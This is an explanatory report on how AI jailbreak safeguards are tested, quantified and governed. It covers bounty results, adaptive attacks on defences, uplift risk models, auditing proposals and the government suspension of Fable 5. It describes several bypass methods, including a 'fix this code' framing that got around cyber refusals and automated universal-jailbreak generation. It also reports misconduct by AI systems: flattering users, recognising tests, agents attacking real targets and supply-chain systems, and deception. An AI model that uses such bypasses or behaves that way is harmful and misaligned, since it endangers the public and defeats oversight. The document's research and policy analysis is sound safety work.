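| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | The working time skilled testers need to find one | How quickly others can copy it |
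| Usefulness of the unlocked answer | How close the answer comes to what the model would give without safeguards | How hard the answer was to get |
| False positive rate | The share of harmless requests that the safeguards block | How much each wrongful block matters to the user |
| Time to detect and fix | The time from when a jailbreak first works until it stops working | Jailbreaks that nobody detects |

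Testers need to define "jailbreak" before they can count jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one subject. Clymer and colleagues require a universal jailbreak to produce the same response as a model without restrictions. A jailbreak that works on 80% of requests but gives somewhat worse answers could be universal under the first definition and not under the second. Developers and hackers also dispute what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

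*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) criticises most automated graders for focusing on whether an answer is harmful. That is too coarse a test of whether an attack succeeded, because an answer can sound alarming without being useful to a criminal.

Testers have another reason to measure usefulness separately. Earlier research found that complicated jailbreaks make a model worse at its task, which gave defenders some extra protection. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models and found that this protection shrinks as models become more capable. The weakest model lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while the most capable lost 7.7%. The strongest jailbreak barely reduced the models' performance. The researchers advise developers not to count on any meaningful loss of performance when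 they argue that a model is safe.

When expert testers find no jailbreak, the average time needed to find one may still be well below the hours they spent. SC Media reported that a public bounty on Fable 5 involved an estimated 1,000 hours of effort and produced no universal jailbreak. If discoveries arrive at random at a steady rate, that result rules out, with 95% confidence, only averages below roughly 330 hours. With an average of 400 hours, for example, there would still be about an 8% chance of finding none in 1,000.

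Testers should measure the false positive rate and the attack success rate at the same settings, because lowering one tends to raise the other. When Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 after release, the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Testers also need a way to compare jailbreaks, since one that unlocks a single mediocre answer is much less serious than one that anybody can paste into a chat window. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating each jailbreak by how much capability it provides, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

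### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to break a safeguard and all of them fail. The true success rate, *p*, could still be above zero. Each attempt has a 1 − *p* chance of failing, so the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 1%. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no successes would be below 5%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of attempts.

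If the true rate is 0.5%, the safeguard would block all 300 test attempts about 22% of the time. If attackers make 500 attempts after release, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. A safeguard can therefore pass a properly run test and still be very likely to fail in use, even though it has not weakened. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts, all of them blocked, to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%.

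Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and of the same kind. Three hundred rewordings of the same trick may provide little more evidence than one attempt, because whatever stops the first will probably stop the rest. If the testers tried ten methods 30 times each, the upper limit for any one method is about 10%, and the calculations give no limit for a method they didn't try. The limits for individual methods matter because attackers can choose whichever method works best.

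The rule of three can also mislead when few of the conversations tested involve someone at risk. In a separate check, Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians review 600 of the 20,000 conversations, chosen at random. They found no case in which someone at risk went without crisis resources, and three divided by 600 gives an upper limit of 0.5%. That limit is low mainly because few users were at risk. Only six of the 600 conversations involved a confirmed risk, and six successes out of six are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 39% for people at risk.

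### From red-team results to an estimate of risk

None of these measures shows whether a safeguard is strong enough. A safeguard that takes experts 60 hours to bypass may be enough to stop a prankster but not someone planning a massacre. The AI Security Institute worked with outside researchers on an example, by Clymer and colleagues, of how to use such results in deciding whether to release a model.

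A developer can sometimes argue that its model is too weak to help much with the harm in question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case. Clymer and colleagues assume that the model can help, so their own argument for safety depends on the safeguards. The attackers they consider have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and would each spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

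The hypothetical developer first has specialists write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. Red-teamers try to get the answers and record how long each one takes. A grader scores every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Banning red-teamers' accounts would interrupt their work, so the main test leaves the accounts open and the developer adds the time it would take to get a new one, which a separate team measures. The resulting curve shows how much effort it takes to get a given number of answers.

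An "uplift model" then estimates risk from the effort needed to get past the safeguards. In a simplified version with invented numbers, 20 novices a year attempt the harm, and each needs 100 answers from the model. Without safeguards, each gets five answers a day, finishes in 20 days, and then has a 10% chance of success. The red team's results suggest that getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, so a novice needs 80 days to reach the same 10% chance.

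A safeguard reduces expected damage by making attacks take so long that more people give up. Suppose it raises the time a novice needs from 20 days to 80. If half of novices would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 80, the expected number of successful attacks falls from 1 a year to 0.1. The developer then subtracts the attacks that would succeed without the model, say 0.02 a year, and multiplies the remaining 0.08 by the damage per attack. If each attack causes $1 billion in damage, the safeguarded model adds $80 million a year in expected damage.

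The full model replaces these single figures with curves. Its formula for the risk in any scenario is:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards stretch *p*(*t*) over time, so attackers take longer to reach any given chance of success. The added risk is the result with the safeguarded model minus the result with no model.

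The developer sets a threshold in advance and does not release the model if the estimate is above it. With a threshold of $100 million, the model in the example could be released. After release, the red team keeps working and also looks for jailbreaks on social media and black markets. If the estimate is rising toward the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

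Clymer and colleagues test the one-month limit with a simulation. A universal jailbreak suddenly appears, and novices partway through an attempt continue as if the model had no safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month response is fast enough.

### The weakest assumptions

The result in this example depends heavily on how long attackers will persist, which no red team can measure. If 15% of the novices would keep going for 80 days, instead of 5%, the added damage in the simplified version rises from $80 million to $280 million, well over the threshold, even with the same red-team results. Developers would have to estimate persistence from expert surveys, and experts have few cases to learn from.

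The three months in the simulation start when the jailbreak appears, but the one-month response limit starts only when the developer identifies the growing risk, so the developer has about two months to notice the jailbreak. That may be enough for a jailbreak that spreads on social media, but the developer might never notice one that a small group keeps to itself.

Another assumption in the model is that the number of attempts is the same with or without the AI system. But people who would never have tried an attack could decide to try if an assistant makes it look achievable. A developer can allow for this by entering a deliberately high number of attempts, but has little evidence for choosing that number.

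Clymer and colleagues say that their argument is hard to make when an attacker needs only a few requests, because the developer probably couldn't respond in time. Many cyberattacks may need only a few, particularly when an agent does the work. The argument also covers only novices, so a developer would have to show separately that its model doesn't add much to what skilled criminals or governments can do.

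Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it's generally better than having no model. That seems right, as long as nobody treats the output as a measurement. The model is useful mainly because it makes the developer write down guesses such as the 5%, which critics can challenge much more easily than a bare claim that the safeguards are "robust".

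### When a test differs from real use

Testing before release can overstate how well a safeguard works because only a limited number of people test it for a limited time, whereas after release anyone can attack it and share a method that succeeds. Results can also be misleading if the developer trains the safeguard on the red team's attacks and then reports how well it stops those same attacks. In the example safety case, the developer mostly avoids this by training on the red team's requests only when it patches a jailbreak as it would after release.

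Models can often tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's line of closed models, the newest did best. The study asked the models directly, so it shows what they can recognise when prompted, not how often they consider unprompted whether they are in a test.

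A model that recognises a test might refuse more often than it would in real use, which would make its refusal training look stronger than it is. The evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied across models. It also cites work on open-weight models in which adding or removing explicit statements of awareness had little or no effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that there are several kinds of awareness and that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind the test measured. The example safety case assumed in 2025 that models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing, but a developer should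 now provide fresh evidence for that. The problem is probably smaller for a separate classifier, which only labels text.

The tested version may also differ from the one people use. For the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers turned off the model's cyber classifiers to see what it would attempt without them. That suited their purpose, but the results describe the model rather than the protected product. Safeguards can also change between testing and release. Anthropic's evidence for its new safeguards in May 2025 included large-scale red-teaming of earlier versions of the classifiers, along with tests of versions close to release.

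Even small differences in setup can change a test's results. Mock and colleagues ran their simulated conversations with and without a system prompt that identified the user as a teenager and gave the chatbot instructions for keeping them safe. The overall failure rate was 24.9% with the prompt and 43.3% without it. Testing a model through its API may therefore provide little evidence about an app built on the same model. GovAI recommends that developers report separately on each major way they offer a model.

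Making a test more realistic can make it dangerous. The AI Security Institute used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests, because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used that access against real targets. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and later introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Those changes protect bystanders, but a criminal's agent will not face the same restrictions.

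## How well do current safeguards hold up under attack and in ordinary use?

Government testers who attack models with the developers' cooperation have produced some of the broadest evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. The institute's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for every system they attacked. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

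The institute tested the safeguards on two leading models, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert broke one model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. Breaking the other's took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, and a novice would probably have needed far longer.

That 40-fold difference comes from only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute saw much less progress elsewhere. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

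The institute found that a model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks from a public competition. It attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into their defences and which models they choose to protect. If that is right, weak safeguards usually result more from companies' decisions than from the limits of the technology.

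### What classifiers added

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained safety classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They then offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would make the protected model answer ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Sharma and colleagues concluded that none of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got all ten answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

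One reported attack seemed to succeed, but this was attributed to a software error that let part of an answer through after the classifier had flagged it. That is a fair way to judge the classifier, but a real attacker would still have received that part of the answer, whichever component failed.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical as a product. Sharma and colleagues built a less restrictive version to block requests about chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance, though the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

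Anthropic then invited the public to attack a protected model for a week. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight chemical-weapons questions. The safeguards held for five days. Over the next two days, four participants got through all eight, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal.

Anthropic points out that attackers in the demonstration had immediate feedback from a grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, and that it did not repair the classifiers during the week. Even so, the best-known result, thousands of hours of attempts without a universal jailbreak, came from a prototype that blocked nearly half of all traffic.

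In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested the older design and compared it with three successors. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One successor, an exchange classifier, reads the model's answer together with the request that led to it. The two later systems work in two stages, as Fable 5's classifiers do.

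| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty, but outside experts found some | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. That is about a quarter of the rate for the older design, but a single discovery is weak evidence. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage system's rate, the chance of finding one or none would have been nearly 50%. The bounty terms and the protected models also changed between tests.

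The reduction in computing power is clearer, since the final version needs about an eighth as much as the two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but they measured the older design at 0.073% themselves, so the improvement in false positives looks modest. Later products may not have such low rates, since Fable 5 launched with a much wider safety margin.

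### When attackers adapt

Academic defences have done much worse. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Those evaluations had generally used fixed lists of known attacks or generic automated attacks with little computing power. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead tailored its attacks to each defence and kept revising them based on the results.

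Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that rearrange or mark text in the prompt let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. In a separate competition with over 500 participants, people beat the defences in every scenario, while a fixed attack succeeded in none. Several of these defences target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email. The victim of a prompt injection is usually the user.

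These results contradict Anthropic's less than they seem to. The 12 defences did not include Constitutional Classifiers, and Anthropic's bounty hunters could adapt too, since they knew how the system was built and got feedback on their answers. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Both sets of experiments suggest that persistent attackers eventually get through, so the most useful measure is how much effort they need. A near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks is almost no evidence that a defence is strong.

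Automation may reduce the expert effort needed to break safeguards. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers used an automated system to turn a weak jailbreak of its defences into an effective universal one. Anthropic used the result to improve its safeguards. If such tools spread, expert hours will become a less useful measure of how difficult an attack is, because a program can do much of the work.

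### Differences between companies

In the jailbreak search described earlier, Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on each company's model, so the results can be compared directly. They found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate that finding one costs about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost above $14,000, if one exists at all. These figures are for searches using FAR.AI's own tools, which already contain the components of known jailbreaks.

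A newer version of a model isn't always safer in every subject. Expert-guided attacks found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other four subjects, the newer model did about as badly or worse.

An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can also try Grok, so Anthropic's safeguards protect the public only from harm that attackers can't cause with a more weakly defended model.

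Fable 5's clean result doesn't extend to adaptive attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports an automated test of both models with 7,826 harmful requests. Both resisted most attacks, and fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked. Most of the attacks that succeeded were adaptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results also differ considerably between tests. It refused only 59% of requests on OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 91.5% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Sol. OpenAI presents its figures as evidence of better refusal training, but Sol also has classifiers that can block what the model itself would answer. Those classifiers may partly explain FAR.AI's result, as may its different attacks and stricter standard for success. Ranking models on figures from separate tests is therefore likely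 to mislead.

### Open-weight models after further training

An attacker can retrain an open-weight model instead of searching for a prompt that works, and Davies says such models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. But experts at the UK AI Security Institute took about as long to break open-weight models as the less well-defended closed ones. A company that invests little in safeguards may therefore gain very little protection by keeping its weights private.

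Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more promising than adding defences after training. In 2025, EleutherAI's filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as those defences had withstood. However, the models were fairly small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't test beyond 10,000 steps. An attacker with more data and money could train them for longer.

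An October 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute gives more reason for caution. It found that filtering in open-weight protein models, which work with the building blocks of proteins instead of ordinary language, was effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", meaning further training. This finding and the earlier one concern different kinds of model, and both may be right. A developer who relies on filtering should test it on the model it plans to release, with as much retraining as a serious attacker could carry out.

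### Failures without an attacker

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version agreed with users far too readily. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in an account published that May. Before release, it had run automated tests, safety tests for dangerous answers, spot checks by experts and a trial with a small number of users. The automated results looked good and the trial users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for excessive agreement and decided to release the update.

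OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The trial then measured, in effect, whether users liked the result, and it was likely to favour flattery because people often like being agreed with. More jailbreak testing would not have helped, since nobody was attacking the model. OpenAI said it would in future treat problems like this as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence came from experts' impressions rather than formal measurement.

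OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its protections can weaken as a conversation grows, including for people who are not trying to get around them. In *GPT-5.5 Instant*, safety documentation for a later model, the company says it has improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise subtle warning signs across long, high-stakes conversations. OpenAI's overview for Astra reports safer answers in high-risk situations and fewer needless refusals, but gives no figures for either.

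The failures that Mock and colleagues found with simulated teenagers suggest that safeguards still needed a lot of work in 2026. But their test conversations were short, and testers have much less evidence about how safeguards hold up when someone confides in a chatbot every night for two months.

Agents can also fail without an attacker, and the evidence on a single model conflicts. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built tests that gave a model very hard exploit-writing tasks and tempted it to break into the surrounding systems instead. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

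The UK AI Security Institute then ran its own simulations and found that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Astra may well behave better than they do in the situations OpenAI tested and worse in the institute's. But a customer who had read only OpenAI's results would have had no reason to expect the institute's finding.

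### Do stronger safeguards reduce harm?

Comparisons are most reliable within a single study that tests every model the same way, as FAR.AI's did. Across studies, even figures in the same unit can measure different things. The institute's seven hours is how long one expert took to succeed, while the 1,736 hours for Anthropic's final classifier is the combined effort of many people, most of whom found nothing. The one person who found a high-risk vulnerability needed 30 hours. The ratio of the two figures, about 250, therefore greatly overstates how much stronger the classifier is than the model the institute broke.

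None of these studies measured whether stronger safeguards led to fewer attacks or injuries. Sharma and colleagues come closest, with a simple model of a multi-step weapons project. They assume, based on their most successful red-teamer, that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If a project had ten steps and needed a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

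Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative, and its assumption that the steps are independent is doubtful because a jailbreak that works for one step may well work for the next. The attacker can also retry a failed step or look up the answer elsewhere.

Safeguards could also reduce harm if getting around them makes a model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Such a model would be a poor guide for an amateur who can't tell good instructions from bad. But Zhu and colleagues later found that the most capable models lose little performance when jailbroken, so developers can't rely on this effect.

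Direct evidence that safeguards prevent harm would be hard to collect. A developer can count the requests it blocks, but it can't see whether the people who made them gave up, switched to another company's model or were only curious. Lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to deaths, but allegations cannot show how often a safeguard fails or how many people it has helped.

The UK AI Security Institute makes a more modest case for safeguards. It argues that they delay the spread of dangerous abilities. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so dangerous abilities will eventually reach people who use no safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models give governments and companies time to prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software. The institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer".

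Even perfect safeguards on a closed model might keep its cyber abilities from attackers for only about half a year, until open-weight models catch up. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

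## Who decides whether a safeguard is good enough?

Safeguards that hold attackers back for six months may justify releasing a model, depending on how much harm people are prepared to risk. The developer usually makes that judgement. It chooses which dangers to guard against, decides how capable a model must be before it needs extra safeguards, runs the tests and interprets the results.

### How developers assess themselves

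Large developers set out their rules in documents called frontier safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, lists twelve companies that have published one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The frameworks rely on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. For example, a company might set a threshold where a model could guide a novice through writing ransomware. The company can release a new model with ordinary safeguards if tests put it below the threshold. Otherwise, the company has to satisfy itself that its extra safeguards are strong enough.

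There are good reasons to leave this decision to developers. They have the model before anyone else, they can examine its internals and training records, and their staff know where it is likely to fail. They can also revise a threshold quickly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says cyber thresholds are hard to fix in advance because new vulnerabilities keep appearing and vendors keep patching old ones, so an ability that looks advanced today may soon be common.

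Self-assessment can also stop a release. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

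Shelving a model weeks before launch is expensive, so the decision is evidence that a developer's own standards can constrain it. OpenAI had released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 even though some of its expert testers had doubts, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says stricter requirements are now slowing its releases. But although outsiders hear about the releases a company stops, they have no list of the ones it should have stopped. They also can't tell how close GPT-6.1 Astra came to passing.

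Critics object that the developer is judging its own safeguards. It earns money by releasing a model and loses money by delaying it, yet it also decides whether an ambiguous test result counts as a pass. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical, because companies in other industries have a mixed record of checking themselves.

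Singhal (2026) objects in *The Conscience Fallacy* that developers' frameworks judge models against limits the developers wrote themselves. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on the values of society. Meta's framework, however, commits the company to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable. The objection would hold even if every developer were honest and competent, because the people who are harmed, such as patients in a hospital shut down by a cyberattack, had no say in how much risk of such attacks the developer accepted.

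### Government testers and hired evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release. They don't profit from a launch, and they can work quickly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days.

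Anthropic nevertheless said in June 2026 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Both statements can be true, since a jailbreak that works in long tasks may still unlock only a few kinds of request. But a reader who saw only one statement would judge the strength of the safeguards very differently from a reader who saw only the other. In either case, the developer usually decides what to do about the result.

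Government testers also have political interests. CAISI, for example, is independent of developers but belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which pursues trade and security policies.

Developers also hire private evaluators such as FAR.AI, which is behind the automated jailbreak search described earlier and tests unreleased models for many of the leading companies. Its head, Gleave, writes from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators usually get confidential access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can heavily influence what they test, when they test it and what they publish. An evaluator that needs another contract also has a reason to avoid displeasing the developer.

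### What an audit would add

Brundage and colleagues propose a system closer to financial auditing. An auditor would examine confidential information, check whether the developer's safety claims are true, and compare the developer's practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The auditor would then publish a conclusion, leaving out sensitive details. The audit would cover the whole company, including the models it uses internally and how it makes safety decisions, because testing one product can miss dangers elsewhere.

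Audits vary in depth, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out that the company was deceiving it about anything important.

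Suppose a developer says that its classifier blocks 99% of requests for ransomware. In a low-level audit, the auditor might rerun the test but accept the company's word that customers get the same classifier. In a higher-level audit, the auditor would also check that customers get the same classifier. If audits didn't state their level, the developer could call its classifier "audited" in both cases.

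Brundage and colleagues propose protecting trade secrets by letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Audit conclusions would expire once their assumptions no longer held, since a developer can change a model or its safeguards within days. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

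Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would presumably get more work if audits became normal. That doesn't count against the argument, but it makes the oversight body more important. Audits also address the charge of bias better than they address Singhal's objection, because an auditor could confirm that Meta had followed its framework exactly without asking whether the public would accept the remaining risk.

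### Protecting the people who find problems

Many weaknesses are found by people outside the company who go looking for them. Gleave writes that trying to get harmful answers out of a model breaks developers' usage policies, and that the legal protections companies offer security researchers may not apply, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their normal channels for reporting flaws. Researchers who report a jailbreak may have to sign an agreement not to publish it. The developer then assesses the finding in private and has an incentive to play it down.

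Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith research and auditing if the people doing it follow established practices. Without that condition, an attacker could claim to be doing research. Meanwhile, some developers invite reports under terms they set. Anthropic, for example, opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

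Employees know more than outside researchers and have more to lose. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

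Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the three shared and what the company had authorised. A developer may have good reasons to withhold some information even from an evaluator, such as details of an unfixed security hole. But outside evaluation depends on staff explaining where the weak points are, and the three wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Written rules on what employees may tell a particular evaluator would protect both the employees and the company's secrets.

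### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government overrode a developer's judgement about its own safeguards. Anthropic had released Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos model, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to Anthropic, that the government knew of the planned release and did not object.

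Researchers at Amazon tested the new model that week and found a way around its cyber safeguards. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate, although it also develops its own models. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a review of Amazon's report that Anthropic requested from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws. It refused to look for security problems but agreed to repair the code, which requires finding the flaws first. The researchers then manually turned the output into scripts that could test the repairs.

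Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that the matter escalated when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, happened to have a call scheduled with the White House. Amazon shared its report with officials on Thursday night, according to Axios, and at least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning. On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat.

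At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that put both models under export controls. The letter warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain them, Freifeld reported for Reuters. The controls covered every foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

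### What each side said

Anthropic called the finding a narrow, potential jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said the flaws it had seen demonstrated were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing anything.

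David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the opposing account in a post on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports alongside Anthropic's reply. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that it acted "reluctantly" after he refused. He argued that Anthropic had itself lobbied for regulators to treat Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly say that a way around the safeguards wasn't serious. Sacks said this was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is weaker evidence than an account from someone who made the decision.

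Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under-secretary responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He said CAISI makes such assessments for the department, which leaves open what, if anything, CAISI had found by 12 June. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order and said the law did not require such a review.

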